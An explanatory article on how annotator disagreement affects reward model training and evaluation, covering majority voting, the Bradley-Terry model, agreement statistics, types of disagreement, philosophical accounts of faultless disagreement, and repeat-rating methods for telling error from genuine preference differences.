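# Annotator disagreement in reward model evaluation: labelling error or real differences in preference

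## Preference labels, reward models and the majority vote

Annotator disagreement in reward model evaluation is the problem of how to judge a reward model when the people whose choices set the standard disagree. A reward model takes a user's request and a response and returns a single score, meant to predict how much people prefer that response. Developers build one by copying a language model and training the copy on records of human choices, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced an early public test set for reward models.

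In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot so that its later responses score higher. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025). They can often do without human choices when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. But no program can easily check whether a story is engaging, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to keep collecting human judgments.

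### From five choices to one label

One prompt in MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 pairs of responses, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces parts of the two responses. Response A lists factors to consider, starting with style, in 356 words, while Response B says in 53 words that the choice ultimately depends on personal preference.

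A rater, called an "annotator" or "labeler" in much of the literature, is a person who judges model responses. Suppose five raters compare responses A and B, and three prefer A while two prefer B. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The fraction of raters who chose A is the vote share, written p̂ for a sample. Here p̂ is 3/5, or 0.6.

Raters often mark their preferences on a graded scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a seventh option for pairs in which neither response was valid. It had no option for a tie, to stop raters from avoiding a choice. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce such grades to A or B before training. Lambert cautions that the winner is only the better of the responses shown, and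 that both may be right or both wrong.

The next step is to turn the five labels into one. Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as the standard method, and on the necklace item it gives A as the majority label. The item then enters the training set as a prompt, a "chosen" response (A) and a "rejected" response (B). This format has no field for the vote count, so it does not record the two votes for B.

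Majority voting can bring labels closer to the researchers' judgment, which is useful if that judgment is the target. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, labelers matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the most common label among three labelers matched them 77% of the time. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, because that produced more comparisons for the money. If only one of the five raters, chosen at random, had labeled the necklace item, it would have had a 40% chance of entering the data as a win for B.

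Other rules for combining votes treat the same disagreement differently. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five raters compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three most similar votes and rounded their mean, but discarded any item where those three votes spanned more than two points. Votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be discarded because the three most similar, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also left items out of training if the mean rounded to zero. This excludes votes of −1, −1 and 1, although a plain majority vote would have chosen the first response.

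Under that rule, if the three raters who like A in the necklace example each give −1 and the other two give 1 and 2, the three most similar votes are all −1. The item is kept with the label "A slightly better" and looks unanimous. The rule removes many contested items, but it can also hide the disagreement in others.

The majority also depends on whom the developer hired. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses in MultiPref. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. On 9.2% of these pairs, the experts preferred one response and the crowd workers preferred the other.

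### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from chosen and rejected responses, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all developers start from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use for results in sport:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Suppose necklace response A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.60 that a rater prefers A. Only the difference of 0.4 matters, so scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would give the same probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 in A's favour gives about 0.95.

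During training, an optimiser adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty on each trio is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the chosen response. For the necklace trio, the penalty is about 0.51 at a difference of 0.4 and about 0.05 at a difference of 3.

On the usual interpretation of the formula, each response has one underlying strength, and people's choices are, in Lambert's words, "a noisy reflection" of those strengths. The formula has no term for the rater, so it is as if all five raters tossed the same weighted coin, which comes up A six times in ten. Five tosses of such a coin give exactly three As and two Bs about 35% of the time. On this account, the two raters who chose B see the necklace responses the same way as the three who chose A, and their choices differ only by chance.

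Most developers inherit this account rather than argue for it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says the field has "(unconsciously)" built on the assumption that labels follow such a fixed probability model. Jha similarly describes the implicit view as treating raters as noisy instruments that all measure one quantity. The data rarely allow anyone to check whether it is right. Two of the four public collections that Jha examined gave no way to compare individual raters on the same item.

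### Pairwise accuracy

Reward models are usually tested on pairs of responses that already have a preference label. The model scores each response separately, and its result counts as correct only if the chosen response gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of pairs the model gets right, and random guessing gives about 50%.

On the necklace item, the model counts as correct whenever r_A is larger than r_B, whether the difference is 0.01 or 5. Some researchers use scores that account for the margin or the raters' votes, but most leaderboards report accuracy.

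Accuracy is easy to interpret when the correct label doesn't depend on taste. Lambert and colleagues built much of RewardBench from pairs with a checkable difference, such as working code and code with a bug, and they reasonably expect a good model to choose correctly every time. They contrast this with older test sets of human choices, where disagreement between raters limited accuracy to between 60 and 70%. Malik and colleagues later kept to checkable answers, partly because benchmarks built on preferences are subjective. They ask the model to find the one correct response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

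Many benchmarks still rely on votes because much of what people want from a chatbot has no checkable answer. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, had three raters compare each pair of general responses. It dropped a pair if all three raters gave different answers or if the majority called it a tie, and gave the rest the majority label. A pair that split the raters two to one could therefore stay in, with the same weight as a unanimous one.

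### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Dataset builders usually report how much their raters disagree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of cases in which two raters make the same choice about the same pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group, hired to see whether the results carried over to other people. The paper describes these rates as quite high.

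Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who toss fair coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the first response half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46. If each instead picks the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 73% agreement gives a κ of about 0.16.

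For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted κ, which penalises large differences more than small ones. The raw votes in HelpSteer2-Preference had a weighted κ of 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar votes and dropped the widely split items, and to 0.878 after they also dropped the near-ties. They take this as a sign of reliable data, but discarding the votes that agree least raises agreement whether those votes were careless or sincere, so we cannot tell from the higher figure which they were.

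Critics of kappa mostly object to how Cohen estimated chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* divides the cases on which two raters agree into those due to chance and those due to knowledge. That division suits a medical diagnosis, where there is a fact for both doctors to know, but it is less clear what knowledge would lead two annotators to prefer the same answer to a question about necklaces.

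Raw agreement and kappa are also both averages over many items, and an average alone cannot show whether raters disagree a little about everything or a great deal about some things. Five raters form ten pairs, all of which agree when the raters are unanimous, but only four of which agree when they split three to two. If half the items in a collection are unanimous and half are split 3-2, average agreement is therefore 70%. A collection in which every item divides people about 82 to 18 has the same average.

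### Two items, one label

The necklace item contrasts with an easier one, in which a user asks for three times nine minus seven. Response A gives 20, response B gives 21, and all five raters choose A.

| | Arithmetic | Necklace |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A and B | 5-0 | 3-2 |
| Vote share for A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Majority label | A | A |
| Training example | A chosen, B rejected | A chosen, B rejected |
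| Reward model wins if | r_A > r_B | r_A > r_B |
| Weight in the benchmark | 1 | 1 |

The columns are identical after the second row. This affects comparisons between reward models. Suppose one model scores A higher on the arithmetic and B higher on the necklace, and a second model does the reverse, scoring the wrong sum higher but agreeing with the majority on the necklace. Each matches the majority on one item out of two, so each has an accuracy of 50%. But the first model matches seven of the ten individual choices, and the second matches only three. No model could match more than eight, because the raters disagreed about the necklace.

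Most people would call the second model worse, and the raters' votes support that judgement, but reducing them to a majority label discards this evidence. The loss matters more when many items resemble the necklace, and studies that kept the individual votes have found that such items are common.

Whether a benchmark should hold a reward model to the majority label also depends on why the minority disagreed. Suppose two raters chose response B over the majority's choice, A. If they skimmed A and missed something useful in it, the majority label corrects their mistake, and the benchmark is right to use it. If they read both responses carefully and wanted a short answer, the label records one group's preference as the correct one. Dataset builders have long known that both can happen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to apply reward learning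 to language models, acknowledges that its comparisons lack an unambiguous right answer and that labelers with a similar understanding of the task still disagree when they try to be consistent. Six years later, Wang and colleagues excluded the most contested items from HelpSteer3-Preference on the grounds that either the task was "overly subjective" or the raters had missed something important. Their filter does not distinguish between these two reasons.

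## What a disagreement between raters can be

Raters might choose the short necklace reply, B, over A's list of factors because they are careless or because they like short answers. But a 3-2 split can have at least five causes: labelling errors, non-attitudes, constructed preferences, different readings of the task, and real differences in taste or values.

### Five cases

A labelling error is a label that the rater would withdraw after noticing a slip, a misreading or a missed fact. Suppose one of the two raters skimmed response A and thought it recommended gold without giving reasons. When a colleague points out the list of factors in the response, she changes her vote to A. By this definition, a label can be in the minority without being an error, and five raters can agree on an erroneous label because they all missed the same false statement.

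A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no preference on the matter. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that when the same people answered the same policy questions months apart, many of their answers were almost uncorrelated with the earlier ones. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Similarly, a rater has to pick a response even if she doesn't care how a chatbot discusses necklaces. Pointing out a detail she missed wouldn't correct her label, because she has no preference for it to match.

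Having no attitude differs from finding two responses equally good. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that ties aren't noise, because people don't always rank their options strictly. A rater who reads both necklace responses and values them equally has a view that she could express by choosing "tie". On a form without that option, such as the one for HelpSteer2-Preference, she has to pick one response, and her label looks just like that of a rater with no attitude.

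A constructed preference forms while the rater is answering, and shifts with wording, order or context. A rater who has just read several long responses may prefer B because it is short. If the instructions had stressed thoroughness, she might have chosen A. Psychologists have found many such effects. For example, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases give the same information. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one account in which a person holds many considerations about a topic and answers from those that come to mind at the time. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference therefore contains some information about what the person favours under these conditions.

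Raters may also answer different questions without realising it. The necklace prompt is arguably underspecified, meaning it has several reasonable readings that favour different responses. A rater who takes it as a request for help with a purchase will probably choose A, and one who takes it as a casual question may choose B. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example, in which raters must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. Guerdan and colleagues call instructions ambiguous if they leave the interpretation open like this, and vague if they don't make clear where to draw a line. A choice between two responses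 needs no such line, so vagueness probably matters more on graded scales, where raters must decide when "slightly better" becomes "better".

Raters can interpret the criterion differently, just as they can the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Specialists in psychological testing call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. An average of the answers then has no clear meaning, like an average of some people's heights and other people's weights.

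A real difference in preference is a disagreement between raters who understood the task in the same way and hold stable, opposed preferences. For example, one rater may prefer gift advice that weighs several considerations, while another finds long answers tiresome. Both interpreted the prompt and the word "helpful" in the same way, and each would make the same choice again next month or under slightly different instructions.

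A single rater's label can reflect an error, a non-attitude or a constructed preference even if nobody else judges the item, whereas different readings and real differences in preference require at least two raters. A split vote can have several causes at once. Of the two raters who chose B, one may have misread A and the other may prefer short replies.

### A taxonomy from social science

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, and give each type a signature by which to recognise it and a remedy.

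| Type | What lies behind the label | Signature | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers to satisfy the task | Answers change when the rater sees the item again, or vary wildly on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording of equivalent content | Improve how the task elicits answers; interpret with caution |
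| Measurement artifact | A failure of the measurement process | Illogical ratings of clear-cut content, or items that work differently across groups | Fix the instrument or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude that reflects values or tastes, perhaps not fully settled | Answers stay stable over time and across wordings, predict actual choices and fit related attitudes | Train on the label; use methods that represent diverse preferences |

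Their main argument is that researchers have put much effort into combining or representing diverse preferences, but should first ask whether the labels are preferences at all. A reward model with a separate setting for each rater, for instance, is useful only if each rater has a stable preference for it to learn.

The "measurement artifact" type covers both labelling errors and different readings, which call for different remedies. A developer can screen out a careless rater, but a careful rater who reads "helpful" in an unexpected way needs a clearer criterion. Repeating items may expose the careless rater but not the careful one, who will give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend interviews or comparisons between groups to find different interpretations. They also warn that definitions don't fully solve the problem, because raters can read those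 differently too. In their table, they rate the signal in measurement artifacts as "none", which seems too harsh for different readings because, as they say themselves, such a rater expresses genuine preferences, though about something other than what the developer meant to measure.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that there are statistical models with settings for each rater and item, but argue that the types of disagreement are still needed because each requires its own treatment. A sceptic could object that all disagreement is noise of one kind or another, which a good enough model of this sort would absorb. The types do seem necessary for choosing a remedy, since a more precise estimate of a rater's reliability wouldn't show a developer that "helpful" needs a definition.

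Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are different, but they can look alike in the ratings. A rating that changes when the rater sees the same item again is supposedly the mark of a non-attitude, but a constructed preference can also change if people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore look at the content as well. One rater in their data scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Many considerations could justify such a range for a response about politics or grief, but it is hard to think of any that would for an exchange of greetings.

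Other researchers mainly distinguish error from all other sources of disagreement. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in labels. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the opposing views cannot all hold. She argues that this variation can arise because an item is ambiguous, a rater is uncertain, raters genuinely disagree or several options are correct. She does not count errors, such as slips of attention, as human label variation.

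Human label variation thus includes real differences and different readings, as long as the readings are reasonable. It probably also includes constructed preferences, because Plank assumes that people usually give their best judgement, and a constructed preference may be a rater's best judgement. Non-attitudes fit badly, because a rater who picks a response only to finish the task has neither made a slip nor given her best judgement. The term was designed for tasks such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. It works well for separating slips from defensible answers, but for preference labels we also need to know whether the rater had a preference.

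### Three hard cases

Suppose a rater compares two gift guides and chooses A over B because she likes A's friendly style. She misses that A wrongly describes sterling silver as pure silver, when it contains about 7.5% other metals. Whether her label is an error depends on what she would do if she knew. If she would switch to B, the label is an error, even though she sincerely likes A's style. If she would still choose A because she thinks a gift guide needn't be exact about alloys, the label matches her preference despite her oversight. Her disagreement with a rater who cares more about accuracy is then a real difference in preference.

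Under the definition, a rater who sees the evidence and still insists that sterling silver is pure hasn't made a labelling error, because she won't withdraw her label. Her stable disagreement with the others counts as a real difference. This result is awkward because she is wrong about the silver. If the instructions were to choose the more accurate response, the pair has a correct label even if people sincerely disagree about it.

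Suppose a rater always reads "helpful" as "comforting". If the guidelines define "helpful" as informative and she overlooked the definition, the labels that depend on her misreading are errors, and she would withdraw them if she noticed it. If the guidelines leave the word open, she and a colleague who reads it as "informative" have answered different questions. To check whether they disagree only about the word, we could ask both raters which response is more informative, which is more comforting, and which would be better for this user. If they agree on all three, they differed only in how they read "helpful". If they agree on the first two but not the last, they weigh comfort against information differently, which is a real difference in values. The two cases can overlap, because a rater's values may influence how she reads the word.

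Given the same prompt, the last rater chooses a short answer today and a long one tomorrow. She may have no preference about length. She may form a new preference each day, perhaps because the items before this one happen to be long today and short tomorrow. Or she may be in a hurry today and always prefer short answers when she is in a hurry. Her preference would then be stable but depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data. She may also learn something overnight and decide that today's label was a mistake. The two opposite labels are compatible with all of these explanations, so it would be hasty to discard them as non-attitudes.

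### Faultless disagreement

If two raters read both responses carefully, understand the task alike and hold firm, opposed preferences, it may be that neither is wrong. Philosophers call this possibility faultless disagreement. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines it as a situation in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes the opposite. Both know the paintings and have thought about them enough, and it seems that each may have exactly the view she ought to have.

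Kölbel allows that some disputes about taste involve a mistake. Suppose Bob thinks that the actress Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. He is mistaken, and seeing a photograph of her could correct the mistake. Raters can therefore make labelling errors even when the question is purely one of taste.

A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. One rater believes that A is the better response, and another believes that it isn't. A either is better or isn't, so one of them believes something false. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

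Realists accept this conclusion. On their view, the necklace pair has a correct label, even if nobody can find out what it is. Some add that both raters may have done everything they should, so neither is to blame even though one is wrong. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a position of this kind. Kölbel finds it puzzling, because it is hard to see how someone who has all the evidence and reasons flawlessly could still form a false belief about which actress is prettier.

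Another reply is that the raters don't contradict each other. On this view, when Olivia calls Matisse better, she means only that she prefers him, and when Felicity disagrees, she means only that she herself doesn't. Kölbel objects that we normally distinguish between saying that Matisse is better and saying that we prefer him. Someone who changes her mind after studying the paintings can say that she was wrong to think Matisse better, although she did prefer him at the time.

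The same distinction appears in the wording of rating tasks. "Which response do you prefer?" is a question about the rater, so two raters can give opposite answers and both be right. "Which response is better?" seems to be about the responses themselves. The scale for HelpSteer2-Preference used the word "better", although the dataset's name describes the answers as preferences. If they are preferences, a pair of responses has no correct label beyond what each rater reports, and the majority label only shows which response more raters preferred.

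Kölbel himself rejects the assumption that a proposition must be true for everyone or false for everyone. He thinks a proposition can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's, and that a person is mistaken only if she believes something untrue from her own. The number of chairs in a room is the same from every perspective, so a disagreement about it indicates an error, but whether sardines are tasty can differ between perspectives. On this view, each rater of the necklace responses has her own correct label, which she may fail to give, but no single label for the pair is correct for everyone. This closely fits the definition of a labelling error as a label that the rater herself would withdraw.

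The philosophical dispute is still open. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that a realist can account for such cases too, so we can't infer relativism just because they occur. Benchmark builders don't have to resolve the dispute, because even if one of two careful, informed raters is wrong about the necklace responses, more careful reading won't show which. A benchmark that enforces one of their labels rewards models for agreeing with that rater.

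### Hume's standard of taste

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) makes the classic case for ranking some tastes above others. Hume argues that when two works are far apart in quality, nobody believes the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. He says that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, equal to Milton would be as extravagant as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He grants that some people prefer the lesser writer, but says that nobody pays attention to their taste. He thinks it natural to look for a standard that can settle such cases by "confirming one sentiment, and condemning another".

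Hume finds the standard of taste in the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense and delicate perception, have practised and compared many works, and are free from prejudice. To illustrate delicacy, he retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel, and one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Both are laughed at until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. A rater in the minority may similarly be the only one to notice a real flaw in a response. On Hume's view, a pair of stories can have a correct label, but a vote among whoever signed up for the work is an unreliable way to find it.

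Hume's view is an argument for choosing raters carefully. On some MultiPref pairs, for example, both experts preferred one response and both crowd workers preferred the other. A follower of Hume would ask which raters had more practice in judging such responses, and whether any of them had a prejudice, such as a habit of favouring formal prose.

Critics have called Hume's reasoning circular because he seems to define good art by the verdicts of true judges, and true judges by their ability to recognise good art. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume has a way of identifying good art that doesn't depend on those verdicts. Developers can run into the same problem when they select "expert" raters by how often those raters agree with the developers' own labels. They then need some other evidence that those labels are good.

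Hume also sets a limit to the standard. He considers differences blameless when they come from temperament, age or the customs of a country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume sees no sense in declaring one of these preferences correct. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and interprets the judges' joint verdict as including blameless differences, so the judges needn't agree on a single ranking.

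Hume and Kölbel both think that people can make mistakes about taste, and both allow that some disagreements involve no mistake. They disagree about a reader who knows both poets well and still ranks Ogilby above Milton. Hume would call this taste absurd, while on Kölbel's account it is a mistake only if it is untrue from the reader's own perspective. This difference matters most for a benchmark when some raters sincerely prefer a response that is much worse than the other by the standards of experienced readers. When two competent responses differ only in length or tone, as in the necklace example, neither philosopher gives us much reason to expect a single correct label.

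### Noise, signal or an end in itself

People who agree that raters can disagree without either making a mistake may still differ about how to handle such disagreement. Xu and colleagues describe three attitudes towards it, which they present as successive stages in the history of language technology.

The oldest view treats disagreement as noise. It dates from early systems that did narrow tasks, such as picking out the names in a text, where experts supplied the labels and people assumed each item had one right answer. Researchers who take this view usually settle disagreements by majority vote or drop the items on which raters agree least. This is sensible for an arithmetic item, because anyone who chose the wrong sum would want to correct it.

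From the 1990s onwards, as crowdsourcing spread and researchers turned to subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, some began to treat disagreement as a signal. They keep the individual labels because a model may learn more from them. Plank cites evidence that training only on items with high agreement can make a model worse, and suggests that richer labels might let it learn from fewer items. This reasoning gives no grounds for keeping individual votes that don't improve a reward model.

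Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), even when it doesn't improve performance, because they think it embodies the plurality of human values. They concede that this takes more money and computing power. They also recognise that some decisions must have a single outcome. For these they recommend the practice of courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. Response A could likewise win the necklace comparison while the two votes for B stayed in the dataset.

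This argument applies only to labels that express somebody's values. Xu and colleagues define human label variation to exclude errors, but a dataset doesn't show which labels are errors. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer response A and the other 20 have no preference and choose at random. About 90 will vote for A and 10 for B. A developer who preserves this distribution gives a tenth of the weight to a preference for B that no rater holds. Ghafouri and colleagues have a similar worry, that researchers mistake confusion over the instructions for moral disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues point out that using soft targets, which are label distributions in place of single labels, assumes that the ratings are free of error.

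Xu and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to separate errors from legitimate variation, and that raters' written explanations only partly help. In one of their examples, two MultiPref raters compared answers to whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One preferred a firm "no" and the other an answer that left the question open. Xu and colleagues present this as a difference in preferences about content. That is plausible, but few people have settled views about the sentience of language models, so either rater might have chosen differently a week later.

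The objection is much stronger against training or scoring a reward model on the raw distribution than against keeping the individual labels. A developer who keeps each label, along with the rater's identity and reasons, can remove errors once they are found, whereas storing only the majority label makes it impossible to recover the minority's preferences, even if they later prove to be genuine.

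## Why a split vote does not show whether raters err or differ

Even a dataset that keeps every vote usually has only one vote from each rater on each item. That isn't enough to explain a split, as two imaginary populations show.

In a wavering population, every rater picks response A with probability 0.6 each time she sees the item, as in the usual interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model. In a divided population, 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. In a poll of either population, about 60% of the votes go to A.

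Raters also agree with each other equally often in both populations. In the wavering population, two raters both pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both pick B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. In the divided population, two raters both belong to the group that likes A with probability 0.36 and both belong to the other group with probability 0.16, so they also agree 52% of the time.

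In both populations, each randomly chosen rater picks A with probability 0.6, whatever the previous raters picked. So no statistic based on one label per rater for this item can distinguish the populations, however many raters we hire.

Having the same raters judge the item again distinguishes the two populations. A rater in the wavering population repeats her label 52% of the time, while a rater in the divided population always repeats hers.

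### The formula for self-agreement

Real populations probably lie between these extremes. Let p_i be rater i's own probability of picking A, and let p be the average of p_i over the population. Two different raters chosen at random agree with probability

between-rater agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p + 2p²

A single rater who judges the item twice picks A both times with probability p_i² and B both times with probability (1 − p_i)². The average over all raters is

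self-agreement = 1 − 2p + 2 × mean(p_i²)

The variance of p_i, which measures how much raters differ in their probabilities, is Var(p_i) = mean(p_i²) − p². Replacing mean(p_i²) with p² + Var(p_i) gives

self-agreement = between-rater agreement + 2 Var(p_i)

In the wavering population, everyone has the same p_i, so the variance is zero and the two kinds of agreement are equal. In the divided population, p_i is 1 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. The variance is then 0.24, so raters agree with themselves 100% of the time, 48 points more than the 52% agreement between raters.

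| Population | Votes for A | Between-rater agreement | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 20% always pick A; the rest toss a fair coin | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Half pick A 90% of the time; half pick it 30% of the time | 60% | 52% | 70% |
| 60% always pick A; 40% always pick B | 60% | 52% | 100% |

The formula holds for each item, so it also holds for averages over many items. A developer can subtract average between-rater agreement from average self-agreement and halve the result to estimate how much raters differ. Psychologists use a similar idea, reliability, to assess tests. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain that reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from stable differences between them. For a single vote, that share is Var(p_i) divided by p(1 − p). It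 is 0 in the wavering population, 1 in the divided one, and 0.375 when half the raters pick A 90% of the time and half pick it 30% of the time.

A positive variance in how often raters pick A doesn't mean that anyone prefers B. If 20% of raters always pick A and the rest toss a coin, B gets 40% of the votes although nobody prefers it, and raters who see the item twice make the same choice 60% of the time. Both figures would be the same if half the raters picked A 80% of the time and the other half picked it 40% of the time, but then half the raters would lean towards B. Showing the item a third time would barely help to tell the two cases apart, because the share of raters who pick A all three times is 30% in the first and 28.8% in the second.

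A small study of similarity judgements shows the kind of gap that the formula describes. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight raters score the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Each rater scored three pairs again, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. All 24 repeat scores for overall similarity were within one point of the originals, but scores from two different raters were that close in only 78% of comparisons. After correction for chance, raters agreed with each other least about similarity of meaning, yet they repeated their own scores exactly most often on that measure (19 times out of 24).

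These raters apparently had stable but different standards. However, 24 repeats are few, and people may be more consistent when judging similarity than when choosing between responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who had slightly preferred one response chose it again three days later in only 17 of 29 comparisons.

### Three responses and a majority cycle

Comparisons among three or more responses can sometimes rule out a single shared score without repeats. Suppose a prompt has a short response (A), a detailed one (B) and a funny one (C). A third of the raters rank them A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B.

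| Pair | Who prefers the first reply | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | The A-B-C and C-A-B camps | 2/3 for A |
| B against C | The A-B-C and B-C-A camps | 2/3 for B |
| C against A | The B-C-A and C-A-B camps | 2/3 for C |

Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. To reproduce these votes, a Bradley-Terry model would need r_A to be larger than r_B, r_B larger than r_C, and r_C larger than r_A, which is impossible. Its closest fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50-50 vote on every pair. Any other formula that always gives the higher-scoring reply more than half the votes fails in the same way. Assuming noisier raters brings the predicted votes closer to 50-50 but never produces a cycle.

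A small sample of votes can produce a cycle by chance, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If an odd number of raters vote on each of the three pairs by tossing fair coins, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. A developer therefore needs enough votes to be confident that each majority is not due to chance.

Opposed camps don't always produce a cycle, either. If 60% of raters rank the replies A-B-C and 40% rank them C-B-A, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the vote. These votes still don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which a 60% vote corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. A should therefore be about 0.8 ahead of C and beat it with about 69% of the vote. But distinguishing this pattern from chance with reasonable confidence would take roughly 300 votes on each pair.

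Even a well-established cycle doesn't prove that there are camps. Each pair might draw everyone's attention to a different quality, such as length for A and B, detail for B and C, and humour for C and A. If every rater then picked the majority's favourite in each pair with probability 2/3, the votes would split the same way as in the example with camps. To distinguish the two cases, a developer could ask each rater about all three pairs. With camps, no rater would contradict herself. If raters instead chose independently on each pair with probability 2/3, a third of them would choose in a cycle (8/27 in the majority's direction and 1/27 in the other).

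### What repeated items can miss

The formula for self-agreement assumes that a rater judges the item afresh the second time. Suppose raters in the wavering population remember half their labels and repeat those to seem consistent. Self-agreement then rises from 52% to 76%, and the formula gives a variance of 0.12. This is half the variance of the divided population, even though these raters don't differ at all.

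A longer gap between the two judgments makes memory less of a problem. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader labelled the same texts three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. But a long gap also gives raters time to learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels people gave to the same texts before and after a period of annotation work, to study how their competence developed. Someone who changes her label after such practice may have had a view both times, and a better one the second time.

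Keeping the responses in the same positions when a comparison is repeated also makes raters look more consistent than they are. If 60% of raters always click on the left-hand response and 40% always click on the right-hand one, the results will match those of the divided population even if nobody reads the responses. When the developer swaps the positions for the repeat, these raters' self-agreement falls to zero.

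Low self-agreement is also hard to interpret, because the changes may have a pattern. Shvets's reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader placed the boundaries fairly consistently, with a κ of 0.47 to 0.73 between readings, but κ for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the reader started the same function one step earlier or later than before about twice as often as chance would predict. Shvets studied one person and designed this test after noticing the pattern, so the finding is tentative. Still, it suggests how someone with an orderly view of a text could do badly on a simple repeat test. Similarly, a rater who prefers short replies only when she is in a hurry would look unstable to a developer who didn't know when she was in a hurry.

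Conversely, a stable misunderstanding can look like a real difference in preference. In the "Cheesehead" example from Guerdan and colleagues, the American and the Dutch rater will each give the same label every time they see the sentence, yet they may agree completely about which words are derogatory.

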